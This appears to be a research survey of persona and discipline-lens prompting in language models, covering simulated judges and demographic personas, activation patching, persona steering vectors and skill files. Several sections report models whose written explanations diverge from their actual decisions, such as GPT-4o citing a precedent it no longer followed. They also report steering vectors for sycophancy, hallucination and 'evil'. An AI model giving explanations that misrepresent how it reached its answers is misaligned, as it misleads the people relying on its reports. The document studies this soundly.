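Ding and colleagues found the clearest sign that models can use a viewpoint's vocabulary without reasoning from it. Under deontology, the explanation contradicted the answer 14% of the time, the highest rate for any viewpoint. A typical explanation stated a rule against harming innocent people, but the answer was based on consequences when the stakes were high.

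A written explanation can affect a model's verdict only if it comes before the verdict. The prompt in *Where Paths Split* (Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci, 2026) asks for a verdict and then for one sentence beginning "From a [ethical framework] perspective". That sentence can't have helped to produce the verdict unless the model had already reasoned in a trace. The trolley prompt also put the answer before the explanation, so the written argument couldn't affect the answer, though the viewpoint still could because it was in the system prompt. Zhou and colleagues put the analysis first, so it could have affected the verdict.

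Reasons that a model writes before its conclusion may still be shallow. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, avoided naming theories in their prompts, partly because a model might simply match "utilitarian" with "maximize welfare". That match may satisfy a user who only wants a reminder to consider welfare, but to show what utilitarianism implies, the model has to work out whose welfare changes and by how much.

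Models scored higher when applying some moral theories than others. For *MoReBench* (2025), Chiu, Lee and colleagues had experts in moral philosophy write checklists for 150 dilemmas, 30 for each of five theories. Told which theory to use, the models averaged 65.9 out of 100 for Kantian deontology, 64.8 for utilitarianism, 58.0 for Aristotle's virtue ethics and 56.7 for Gauthier's contractarianism, which bases morality on rules that self-interested people would agree to. Each theory had its own dilemmas and checklists, so those for virtue ethics may have been harder.

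If the difference is real, it limits how much a lens can add. In Madur's experiment, which assigned no lens, the models labelled at least 75% of their own answers utilitarian or deontological. A utilitarian lens may therefore repeat much of what the model would have said anyway. Virtue ethics is more likely to add something new, but the model is also more likely to apply it poorly.

### Simulated judges

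In law, experimenters can compare a model's decisions with those of real judges, a check that moral philosophy rarely allows. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) had GPT-4o decide an appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case differed in whether the defendant was remorseful or contemptuous of the court, a legally irrelevant difference, and in whether the precedent supported upholding or reversing the conviction.

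Sympathy for the defendant influenced the human judges, who on average discounted the precedent. GPT-4o, in the role of an appellate judge, followed the precedent regardless of sympathy, much like the law students in a follow-up to the original experiment. When the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o always upheld the conviction, while most of the judges reversed it. Other models mostly gave the same result. The role therefore produced the reasoning that textbooks recommend, but not the decisions that judges made, which makes it more useful for applying the law than for predicting how a court will rule.

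Posner and Saran then told GPT-4o that sympathy influences real judges and told it to consider sympathy. Its explanations often mentioned the defendant's later work for reconciliation, but sympathy still had no significant effect on its rulings. The precedent no longer had a clear effect either, yet 89% of the explanations still cited it, so anyone reading only the explanations would have thought that GPT-4o was following precedent.

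A legal philosophy may work better as a lens if the prompt describes it in detail. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, tested this on 110 US Supreme Court cases, each with one opinion for the Court and one dissent. A model first read a justice's earlier opinions and placed the justice on fourteen scales, such as whether to follow a law's text or its purpose. It then received this profile, without the justice's name, and predicted how the justice would answer the main legal question in the case.

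Every case appeared twice, once for a justice on each side. Without a profile the two prompts were identical but had opposite correct answers, so accuracy had to be 50%. These are the averages for ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6:

| | No profile | With profile |
|---|---|---|
| Justices who wrote for the Court | 91% | 83% |
| Justices who dissented | 9% | 41% |
| All | 50% | 62% |

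The profiles moved the models' conclusions toward the justices' actual views. If they had only made the answers more random, accuracy would have stayed at 50%. Accuracy ranged from 52% for the smallest GPT-5.6 model to 71% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and on average the models still got most dissents wrong.

Politics doesn't seem to account for the whole gain. In a version that gave recent opinions more weight, removing the conservative-to-liberal scale reduced the gain only from 11.9 to 10.1 points. But the other scales may also reflect politics, and a model may have identified some justices from their profiles. Predicting how a textualist judge ruled also differs from deciding a case as a textualist.

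Political questionnaires are easier to run but less informative. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) compares models with no persona to models with political personas such as "Libertarian Left" and "Authoritarian Right". Some of its prompts state the persona's economic and social principles, so the model needs little reasoning to answer questions about the same subjects. The paper therefore treats the test as a measure of how well a model follows a role.

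### Whether a simulated group resembles the real one

A reader can check an answer written from the viewpoint of a moral theory against the theory's principles, but a group of people has no such principles to check against. To find out whether the prompt "as a 60-year-old woman" produces an authentic view, an experimenter has to ask 60-year-old women, who will disagree with one another.

They often disagree about as much as everyone else does. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, looked at datasets in which people judged subjective questions about language, such as whether a comment was toxic. Social attributes such as age, gender and education explained less than 10% of the variation in people's answers. The usual measure of this share is

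$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $y_i$ is a person's answer, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction from their attributes and $\bar{y}$ the average answer. The typical size of the prediction error shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1 - R^2}$. With an $R^2$ of 0.10, knowing someone's attributes makes the typical error only about 5% smaller.

An accurate simulation should therefore change most answers of this kind only slightly, and adding personas to prompts improved predictions only modestly. A model whose answers changed greatly with each persona would exaggerate the differences between groups.

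The wording of a persona prompt also affects the answers. Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, combined three ways of assigning a role with three ways of describing the person. The prompt could address the model directly ("You are a..."), ask it to think of someone, or take the form of an interview. It could describe the person as "a Hispanic woman", list her attributes one by one, or call her "Ms. Garcia". Across 15 demographic groups, interviews and names tended to produce answers that were less stereotyped and closer to those of real people. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) likewise reports that results depend on how a prompt signals gender, ethnicity or age. An answer from a single wording is therefore poor evidence of what a group thinks.

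One common failure is caricature. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) defines a caricature as an answer that is distinguishable from the default persona's and exaggerates the traits that link the group to the topic. GPT-4 was especially prone to caricature when it simulated political or marginalised groups and when the topic was general and uncontroversial. A general topic may give the model little to use except the identity in the prompt. Caricature also complicates tests of lenses, because an exaggerated answer differs more from the baseline and so looks like a stronger effect.

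Models can also fail by flattening a group, which means making it look more uniform than it is. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, argue that the way developers train models causes both inaccuracy and flattening. Training text rarely records its author's identity, so a model can fail to separate what a group's members write from what outsiders write about them. Training also rewards likely text, which favours a group's typical answer over the full range. The researchers compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 identities and found both problems. Newer models trained in the same way may therefore have them too.

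Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction, and it predicted 17 or 18 in all four versions of the case. The real judges' decisions varied much more with the defendant and the precedent.

Adding detail to a persona doesn't necessarily help, especially if a model invents the detail. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that personas written by language models introduced systematic biases into the simulations that used them (*LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*).

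### When a simplified viewpoint is enough

A defender of lenses can reply that a viewpoint doesn't have to be authentic to be useful. Suppose a model's answer to the congestion charge question "as a wheelchair user" includes the claim that some people can't switch to the underground because many stations have no lift. A planner can check which stations have lifts. If the claim is right, it matters even if most wheelchair users wouldn't have raised it.

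This is a good defence of using lenses to find considerations, but it doesn't justify treating the answer as a report of what wheelchair users want, because they may care more about something the model left out. An answer from a simplified viewpoint also tends to contain the best-known points, which the model might have mentioned without a lens.

Flattening makes this kind of use riskier. If the prompt "as an economist" always produces an argument for the charge, the planner may conclude that economists agree and never learn that some would spend the money on buses first. Asking for the main disagreements among economists would reveal this more directly than asking for one economist's opinion.

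### From social groups to disciplines

Some of these problems probably also apply to disciplines. Economics has rival schools, and training that favours typical text could lead a model to understate the differences between them, as it does with differences within social groups. Results could also depend on how a lens is worded, so anyone testing "from the standpoint of economics" should try several phrasings.

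The argument about outsiders applies less well to economists. They write textbooks and papers under their own names, so a model's training data includes a lot of text that clearly comes from inside the field. The data also includes plenty of journalism about economists, but separating the two should be easier than identifying which anonymous comments came from women. The problem may be worse for fields that publish little or rely on practical skill, such as nursing.

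Social attributes such as age and gender are only weakly linked to opinions, but this doesn't carry over to disciplines. Small effects from social personas are therefore no evidence that discipline lenses have small effects. Training in economics teaches people to ask how drivers will respond to a congestion charge, while being 60 years old doesn't commit anyone to a view on the charge or to a way of reaching one. A discipline should thus influence which considerations an answer includes more than age or gender does, even if economists disagree about the conclusion.

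Moral theories are a closer comparison to disciplines, since they also tell people what to look for. But a theory such as utilitarianism has one central standard, while a discipline has many methods and leaves room for judgment about which to use. A language model given only the name of a theory or discipline could apply utilitarianism correctly and still choose the wrong economic model for a city's traffic. Testing its economic judgment would require asking the same contested questions of enough economists to show where they disagree.

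## What a persona changes inside the model

A model's written explanation may have had no effect on its answer, so some researchers examine the computation instead. With an open model, whose weights anyone can download, they can record the numbers it computes, replace some of them and see whether the answer changes. They have traced how a word such as "bad" in "You are a bad student" affects the final answer, and they have found components that control a persona's manner. There is much less evidence that a persona changes how a model solves a problem.

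### Layers, heads and directions

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, has 16 layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention brings in information from earlier tokens through separate units called attention heads. The MLP processes each token's numbers separately. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's numbers into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability. Activations are the numbers the model computes along the way.

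A list of numbers also describes a point in a space with one dimension per number. If the points for generous answers tend to lie apart from those for selfish ones, an arrow from the average selfish point to the average generous point gives a direction for generosity.

Any change to a prompt changes some activations, so a difference in activations between two personas proves that the model represents them differently, but not that it reasons by a different or better method. A model playing a pirate could do arithmetic exactly as it does without the role, even though its activations represent the pirate throughout. To show that a persona changes the method, an experimenter has to alter the activations that represent the persona and find that the way the model solves the problem changes too.

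### Swapping one word

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, traced the effect of a single word. They told Llama 3.2 1B that it was a good student, a dumb student, an Asian student and so on, for 16 identities in all, and had it answer about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They then used activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another:

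1. They chose two identities, such as good student and bad student, and kept the questions that the model got right as the first and wrong as the second.
2. They ran the good-student prompt and saved its activations.
3. They ran the bad-student prompt and recorded the logits of the four options.
4. They ran the bad-student prompt again, but replaced the output of one component, such as the MLP in one layer, with the saved output.
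5. They measured how much the correct option had gained on the others.

If the replacement helps the correct answer, that component carries something that depends on the identity and affects the choice. The measure is

$$\Delta_r = \left[\ell_{\text{correct}}(P) - \ell_{\text{correct}}(C)\right] - \left[\bar{\ell}(P) - \bar{\ell}(C)\right],$$

where $P$ is the patched run, $C$ the bad-student run without the patch, $\ell_{\text{correct}}$ the logit of the correct option and $\bar{\ell}$ the average logit of all four options. In an invented example, a patch raises the correct option's logit from 2.0 to 2.4 and the average from 1.5 to 1.6, so $\Delta_r = 0.4 - 0.1 = 0.3$. Subtracting the average gives credit to components that help by lowering the wrong options.

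The largest effects came from the MLPs in layers 1–3 and attention in layers 9–11. In the first MLP layer, replacing the activations at the identity word alone had nearly as much effect as replacing them at every word. Only the MLPs near the end of the network affected the answer directly, so the early ones must act through later layers. Poonia and Jain conclude that the early MLPs turn the identity word into a richer representation, which the middle attention layers then use to choose an answer. Results were similar in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, although two other layers also mattered in the Qwen model. Swapping "good" and "sharp", which mean much the same for a student, had little effect.

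These are very small models, and the identities hardly changed their accuracy. Negative identities lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 0.0027 compared with positive ones. Llama 3.2 1B got 272 questions right only as a good student and 245 right only as a bad student, so the good-student identity had a net gain of 27 questions, or 0.2 percentage points.

The way Poonia and Jain selected questions also weakens one of their conclusions. Copying activations from the "helpful assistant" prompt into the "Asian student" run improved the answers, and they took this as a sign that the identity introduces a bias that hampers reasoning. But they had kept only the 262 questions that the model got right as the assistant and wrong as the student. Another 227 questions showed the opposite pattern, and the same patch would probably have made those answers worse. Showing that identity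 personas reduce accuracy requires results from whole benchmarks.

The experiment also provides little evidence about reasoning in the ordinary sense, because the prompt ended with "The best answer is" and the model had to choose a letter without writing out any steps. The path from early to middle layers shows how an assigned identity can affect the answer, but the same path could carry a method, a stereotype or a hint to do badly.

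### Where the role meets the task

An economics lens might change what information a model extracts from a document, or only how it uses that information afterwards. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2025) used activation patching on a related task in *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers*. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters judged whether a passage was relevant to a search query. The prompt described the model as, for example, either a capable search assistant that can rank passages correctly or an unreliable one that ranks them wrongly.

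Information about the role started in the early layers, mixed with the task instruction in the middle layers, and moved to the last token in the later layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the mixing began later, around layer 20. Patching the activations at the query or the passage made almost no difference. The role therefore seems to have affected how the models carried out the instruction but had little effect on how they represented the passage.

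That result may not apply to an assigned discipline. Of the words that varied, the adverb had the most effect, and "wrongly" is closer to an instruction about the task than to an identity. "Wrongly" also doesn't direct the model to anything new in the passage, whereas an economics lens would make prices and incentives more relevant.

Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, tested professional roles, including an engineer, a doctor and a lawyer, with several sentences of description for each. For every role and task, Xu compared the activations from four prompts: a baseline, the role alone, the task alone, and both together. If $\Delta_X$ is the change from adding the role and $\Delta_Y$ the change from adding the task, the simplest guess for the combined prompt is

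$$h_{XY} \approx h_{BB} + \Delta_X + \Delta_Y,$$

where $h_{BB}$ is the baseline activation. Near the start of the answer, and in the early and middle layers, replacing the real activation with this sum barely changed the model's predictions for the next ten tokens.

This is weak evidence against the idea that a role brings a method with it. An engineer's method should affect a design review differently from a poem, which would appear as an interaction between role and task. But the interactions were often large in raw size, even where leaving them out made little difference. Ten tokens are also too few to tell whether the role changes a long argument.

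Xu also checked longer answers from Gemma-2-2B for words typical of each role, such as "scalability" for the engineer. These words appeared in 16 of 24 answers with the role and in 1 of 24 without it. Subtracting $\Delta_X$ at the last token of the prompt had little effect, and the words still appeared in 15 of 24 answers. When Xu removed the role's description from the prompt, a stored activation could not replace it. The model apparently keeps using the description as it writes, so no single point in the computation contains the whole persona.

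### Adding a persona without a prompt

Researchers can also push a model toward a trait at every token of its answer. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, describe a recipe that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. It starts with five pairs of system prompts. One prompt in each pair brings out a trait, such as sycophancy, and the other suppresses it. The model answers the same 20 questions under every prompt, which gives 200 responses. The persona vector is then the difference between two averages:

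$$v = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} h(x) - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x).$$

Here $T$ is the set of inputs with the trait prompts, $N$ the set with the suppressing prompts, and $h(x)$ the activation at a chosen layer, averaged over the tokens of the response. To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of the vector while it writes:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. Because the vector is a difference between averages, it can include any consistent difference between the two sets of responses, such as vocabulary or length. Lu and colleagues found a related direction for how strongly a model shows its default assistant persona.

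Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built a persona vector for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, using moral dilemmas about topics like charity and helping coworkers. They then had the model play economic games. In one, it received $100 and decided how much to give to another player. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with it. Its stated reasons also changed. When they steered it away from altruism, the word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per response. When they steered it toward altruism, "utility" almost never appeared and "kind" became common.

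Steering can therefore change the wording, the content and the conclusion together. But Sun and Zhang also found cases where the change in the model's decisions did not match the change in its reasons. In a game where the model had caused another player to lose money, strong steering tripled an LLM judge's altruism ratings but raised the payment by only half. Steering with a forgiveness vector made the model talk more about rebuilding trust with a player who had betrayed it. The judge rated this as more forgiving, but the model sent that player less money.

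Persona vectors can also miss much of what a persona prompt does. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) compared prompts for ten personas with a steering vector for emotional reactions. The prompts changed how emotionally the models responded, but often barely moved the activations along that vector. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), vectors for roles marked by doubt or scrutiny made two models less sycophantic, even though these vectors were largely independent of the direction for sycophancy. Unlike a vector built to reduce sycophancy, they also preserved accuracy when the user was right. The same behaviour seems to have several possible internal causes, so a shift along one direction is poor evidence about how the model reached its answer.

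### Does steering improve reasoning?

One experiment seems to link a role directly to better problem solving. In *Improving LLM Reasoning through Interpretable Role-Playing Steering*, Wang, Shu and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. They compared questions with and without a role, picked the 15 features that the role raised most, and added them to the activations of models prompted without a role. For arithmetic, the role was a maths teacher, and the features included mathematics, tutoring and problem solving.

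Steering the model by adding the features raised accuracy in 25 of 27 combinations of model, benchmark and number of worked examples. The role prompts raised it in only 12, even though the researchers used the best of five wordings each time. Steering also improved the model's method in one chosen example, where DVD packs cost $107 each with a $106 discount and the question was how many packs $93 would buy. The model divided 93 by 107 without steering, but when steered it subtracted the discount first and correctly answered 93.

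The feature names are weaker evidence than they seem because the researchers averaged activations over the whole input, including the role description. The wording of a prompt about a mathematics teacher who excels at solving problems would be enough to raise features for mathematics, teaching and problem solving. For general knowledge, the role was a quiz contestant, and the features included "quiz", "contestant" and "host".

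The baselines were also weak. On general knowledge questions with five options, Gemma2-2B scored 17.2% without worked examples, which is below the 20% expected from guessing. Steering raised Llama 3.1-8B from 31.9% to 39.8% on the same questions, but only from 72.2% to 72.7% when the prompt included four worked examples. The models had only 150 tokens for each answer, so some of the gain may have come from finishing within that limit or stating the answer more clearly.

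### Three heads for six personas

Izawa and colleagues looked for where persona vectors arise in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They found that the vector's direction changed sharply after one attention layer and then stayed nearly constant. Within that layer, the same three heads, which they call Style Modulation Heads, contributed strongly to all six traits they tested.

To check whether the heads mattered, they gave Qwen prompts that called for a trait and set the output of these heads, and of similar heads in two other layers, to zero. The trait scores fell sharply, which did not happen when they zeroed random heads. Coherence and MMLU scores stayed about the same. Steering only these heads also usually gave a better balance between trait strength and coherence than steering a whole layer.

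Three of the six traits change content as well as style. Sycophancy and hallucination affect which claims a model makes, and evil affects what it recommends. Humour and passion are mostly style, and the sixth trait, which the researchers call "loser", is a persona of chronic helplessness. None of the six is a discipline or a way of solving problems.

The stable MMLU score suggests that the model doesn't need these heads to recall facts. It is weaker evidence that they play no part in reasoning, because steering whole layers lowered MMLU scores by no more than 0.5% for five of the six traits, even when the text had become incoherent. The benchmark could therefore easily miss a change in how the model reasons. When Izawa and colleagues strengthened the harmful traits, steering the heads sometimes reduced MMLU scores and instruction following more than steering a whole layer did. They concluded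 that harmful responses are more than a matter of style.

The number of heads may not stay small in larger models either. In Gemma 3 12B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, such heads appeared in several layers.

Removing these heads would be a good test of a lens. An experimenter could ask for an economist's view of the congestion charge with and without the heads, then compare the answers. If the jargon disappeared but the points about incentives and displaced traffic stayed, the model would be handling an economist's voice and an economist's considerations at least partly separately.

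### Planners and arbiters in a reasoning trace

In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) used eight personas based on a theory of how people work through mathematical problems: interpreter, analyst, planner, solver, explorer, verifier, monitor and arbiter, which commits to a final answer. To build the planner vector, for example, they contrasted "Respond like a strategic planner" with "Do not plan or outline".

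They then measured how closely four models' activations matched each vector as the models worked on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. For persona $k$ at token $t$, the score is

$$s_{k,t} = \frac{\langle v_k, a_t \rangle}{\lVert v_k \rVert},$$

where $a_t$ is the activation and $\langle v_k, a_t \rangle$ multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The researchers call the changing set of eight scores a polylogue, and they don't mean that the model contains eight speakers. On average, the interpreter was strongest at the start and the arbiter at the end, which is what the theory would predict.

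But the vectors may not represent the personas they are named after. Another model labelled each paragraph with the persona it seemed to express. In two of the four models, the activation scores matched these labels better than a ranking based only on how common each label was, and in the other two they matched worse. The eight vectors overlapped so much that they amounted to only about two to four independent directions. They helped predict whether an answer would be correct, but eight random directions did about as well.

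Steering gives stronger evidence. In one example, adding the arbiter vector in the fourth paragraph made a DeepSeek model stop reasoning once it had committed to a solution. That changes the course of the reasoning as well as its tone. For a larger test, Herrmann and colleagues found which personas, in which paragraphs, best predicted correct or incorrect answers. They then strengthened or weakened those personas at those points on 504 new questions:

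| Model | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 63.3% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 62.3% | 64.5% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 44.4% | 48.8% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 53.0% | 38.5% |

The three gains amount to about 4, 11 and 22 questions, and Herrmann and colleagues report no significance tests. If the runs were independent, even the largest gain would be less than one and a half standard errors, while Phi's loss would be nearly five. The runs share questions, so a paired test might be more precise. Steering can damage a model's text, and the researchers chose the layer and strength using a mostly different set of personas, so the loss doesn't prove that the planner or arbiter persona made Phi reason worse. Steering with random vectors of the same strength, as *Playing Devil's Advocate* did, would help separate the persona's effect from general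 disruption.

The vectors also came from instructions that were close to method prompts. "Do not plan or outline" specifies a step to skip, so it is not very surprising that a vector built from such instructions can change the model's reasoning steps. "As an economist" names no steps, but it might still change them. An experimenter could test this by building one vector from prompts that only name economics and another from prompts that spell out an economist's method, then comparing their effects on the reasoning trace.

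## A lens as an imported software library

A prompt such as "from the standpoint of economics" doesn't list any reasoning steps, so if it changes how a model reasons, the model has to supply the steps itself. The lens can be compared to a software library, a collection of functions that programmers can use without writing them. In Python, `import math` gives a program access to the `math` library, and `math.sqrt(2)` then returns the square root of 2. Similarly, naming economics would give the model access to concepts such as opportunity cost and methods such as cost-benefit analysis, which it could then apply to a congestion charge.

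A lens is like an imported library in that a short name can stand for a long method. But a lens is less reliable, because nothing ensures that the model will use the method, use it the same way twice or keep it separate from the rest of the prompt. Instructions written by people who know a field have produced much clearer gains than expert roles, although a badly chosen method can be worse than none.

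### The closest published versions

Chollet, in *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (2023), compares a language model to a database of programs and a prompt to a search query. The programs are transformations that the model learned in training, such as rewriting a poem in another style. In the prompt "rewrite the following poem in the style of Shakespeare", the words "rewrite" and "in the style of" are the key that selects the program, and "Shakespeare" and the poem are its inputs.

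If "from the standpoint of" is the key and "economics" is only an input, the model may be running one general program for imitating viewpoints, with the name of a discipline filled in. Such a program might produce little more than the right vocabulary. On the library analogy, "economics" would itself be the key, and it would retrieve different methods than "history" would. Chollet's account is compatible with both possibilities, and he presents it as one mental model among several.

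The blog post *Invoke shoulder people* comes closer to the library analogy when it calls a person's name "a pointer to a particular way of thinking". But its two examples for models, a serious legal-sounding letter in one writer's manner and an image in one artist's style, are both requests for style, so they don't show that a name also brings in a way of thinking.

*Invoking Experts in Prompts* gives a better example, a leak that a plumber, a hydraulicist and a chemist would each approach differently. The best approach depends on the leak. The post also reports that invoking a machine learning professor significantly improved output on text that was easy to misread as negative. But the professor's title also tells the model the subject, so crediting the expert would require comparing the result with that of a prompt that names only the subject.

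*How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) offers a rival account that doesn't require stored programs. It describes prompts as activating frames, which change what stands out to the model and how it interprets the task. An economics lens would then make prices and incentives more prominent without fetching a separate method. If the lens does fetch a method, the answer should contain its steps, such as estimating how many drivers would switch to the bus at a given charge, whereas a lens that only changes what stands out should produce more mentions of prices but may not include those steps.

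### How far the analogy holds

Python's import line gives a program access to a library that is already installed. An economics lens similarly adds almost no economics to the prompt and relies on what the model learned in training. But a program can't use `math.sqrt` until it imports the library, while a model's answer can include opportunity cost with no lens at all. A lens can at most make a method more likely to appear. If 70% of a model's answers about congestion charges already consider opportunity cost, an economics lens can raise that share by at most 30 percentage points.

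A lens can also fail without warning the reader. Python stops with an error message when an imported library is missing, but a model that knows little about a discipline can still write an answer and present it as coming from that discipline.

Importing a library doesn't run its functions either; the programmer chooses which ones to call and where. With a lens, the model chooses which of the discipline's methods to apply, and it may apply none. ChatGPT's mathematical answer about being alive, for example, mentioned equations but used none.

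Calling `math.sqrt(2)` twice gives the same number, but running the same lens twice can give different answers because of randomness, and rewording the lens can change them further. Chollet expects similar wordings to retrieve similar programs, so "rephrase" should work almost like "rewrite". That may be true on average, but Meincke and colleagues found large differences on individual questions between a polite request and an order.

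A library's functions also stay separate from the rest of the program, so importing `math` doesn't change how the program formats its output. But a model processes a lens together with all its other instructions. In the experiment by Ji and colleagues, adding a role made all eight models worse at following constraints such as word limits. A lens may also weaken over a long session, while a library stays loaded until the program ends.

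### Naming a theory or supplying its principles

If a lens is shorthand for a method, giving the model the method in full should work at least as well. Xu and Sun found that for Kantian and utilitarian ethics, the name alone worked about as well as the name with a definition. Results from literary theory and the philosophy of language are more mixed.

In *Evaluating Humanities Theory Alignment in Large Language Models*, Pichler and Pagel (2026) gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, German texts and statements about them to label. Some prompts listed only the possible labels, and others added the principles of a theory. One theory was David Lewis's account of truth in fiction, which covers what a story states and what it takes over from the real world or from beliefs common at the time. For example, the Thames flows through London in a story set there, even if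 the story never mentions the river. Another was Wolfgang Iser's theory of gaps, the connections that a text leaves its readers to supply.

For Lewis and Iser, the models generally did better without the principles, but the principles helped with Donald Davidson's theory of meaning, where the task was to judge statements as true or false according to a newspaper article.

The models may already have got most of what they needed from the labels. In the Iser task, the third label after "true" and "false" was for things the text doesn't articulate, which is close to the theory's main idea. The prompts without principles also left out the theory's name, so the experiment compares providing a method with providing no lens at all, and doesn't test the effect of the name alone. Each set had only 60 to 170 statements.

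Supplying a method may also fail when the user's version of a concept differs from the common one. Pichler and Pagel cite their earlier experiment on focalization, the perspective from which a story is told. They gave models more and more detail about a revised theory of focalization, but the models kept using the concept they already had. An economist who defines efficiency in an unusual way might have the same problem. Unlike replacing a function in a program, giving a model a new definition doesn't remove the old one, and the model may keep using it.

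### Methods that a model calls on itself

Self-Discover, a prompting technique from 2024, gave models an explicit library of short descriptions of general ways to reason, such as thinking critically or breaking a problem into parts. The model picked the descriptions that suited a type of task, adapted them to it and turned them into a plan, which it followed for each problem. The library didn't include disciplines, so the model was in effect writing its own method prompt.

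Ebouky, Bartezzaghi and Rigotti (2025), in *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools*, came closer to real function calls. They gave models four tools for maths problems:

- "understand question" identifies the main concepts and useful theorems;
- "recall related" writes out similar problems with their solutions;
- "examine answer" checks the reasoning so far for mistakes;
- "backtracking" finds the step that went wrong and suggests other approaches.

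When the model calls a tool, the software pauses the answer and sends the tool's instructions to the same model as a separate request. The software then inserts the result into the original answer, and the model continues. The model's output still determines whether a tool is called, but once it is called, the tool runs and leaves a record. The separate request also omits most of the earlier text.

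Ebouky and colleagues compared the tools with a single prompt that listed eight steps in a fixed order, from restating the problem to verifying the solution. These are the percentages of 50 maths problems that each model solved:

| Model | Plain question | Fixed list of steps | Cognitive tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.8% | 74.0% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 79.6% | 82.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.9% | 47.1% | 60.0% |
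| Llama-3.3-70B | 52.8% | 66.0% | 80.0% |

The tools beat the fixed list by 6 to 14 percentage points. Each problem counts for two points, so the smaller gaps are about three problems.

It is less clear that the particular tools mattered. With Llama-3.3-70B, any one of the four raised accuracy from 52.8% to between 74.9% and 79.5%. Since four quite different tools had nearly the same effect, the gains may share a cause. The prompt that introduced the tools also described the model as an expert assistant, and it included an instruction not to answer without reasoning and a promise of a $1,000,000 reward. The model could also write code. The plain version added only "Solve the math problem" to the question. Calling tools also gave the model more text to reason in, which the comparison didn't control for.

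The tools raised GPT-4.1's score on a 2024 high school competition from 26.7% to 43.3%, close to the 44.6% scored by o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. Current models often have this training, so they may gain less from such tools.

### Skill files

Giving a model a skill is more like installing a library than importing one, because the skill can contain methods the model doesn't know. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, templates or reference material. Skills are for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running programs and reading the results. A harness, the software that connects the model to its files and tools, lets the agent find skills and choose which to open.

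Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, with and without skills that people had prepared. The skills could explain how to handle a type of problem but couldn't contain the answer to the task, and the task instructions didn't mention them. A program checked each result. Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. The size of the gain also depended on the field:

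| Field | Gain in points | Tasks | Without skills | With skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 14 | 42.0% | 70.8% |
| Media production | 24.1 | 5 | 23.3% | 47.4% |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 7 | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 14 | 23.9% | 39.6% |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 9 | 19.1% | 33.3% |
| Office work | 12.6 | 14 | 40.5% | 53.0% |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | 16 | 37.6% | 49.2% |
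| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 8 | 45.7% | 55.4% |

Fields with a lower starting score have more room to improve. Li and colleagues allow for this with the normalized gain, the share of the remaining failures that skills removed:

$$g = \frac{\text{pass rate with skills} - \text{pass rate without}}{1 - \text{pass rate without}}.$$

By this measure, the averages in the table give about 18% for both finance and mathematics, even though finance gained more points, and about 50% for natural science. Li and colleagues think that skills help most with specialised procedures that are rare in training text. If so, a lens can help least in the fields where written instructions help most, because the model has little relevant knowledge to retrieve.

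Some of the average gain comes from how Li and colleagues built the benchmark. They rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, which probably makes skills look more useful than they would on an ordinary set of tasks. Some of the most successful skills also described file formats that the checking program required, which is more about meeting a specification than reasoning. Li and colleagues also didn't control for prompt length. They acknowledge that some of the gain could come from the added text itself, and they suggest testing irrelevant text of the same length.

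One further condition is informative about lenses. Three agents wrote their own skills before starting each task and then worked with only those. Like a lens, this relied on what the model already knew. The changes are in percentage points from the pass rate without skills:

| Harness and model | Skills that people prepared | Skills that the agent wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | +18.2 | −8.1 |
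| Codex with GPT-5.5 | +19.7 | −11.3 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.8 | −11.5 |

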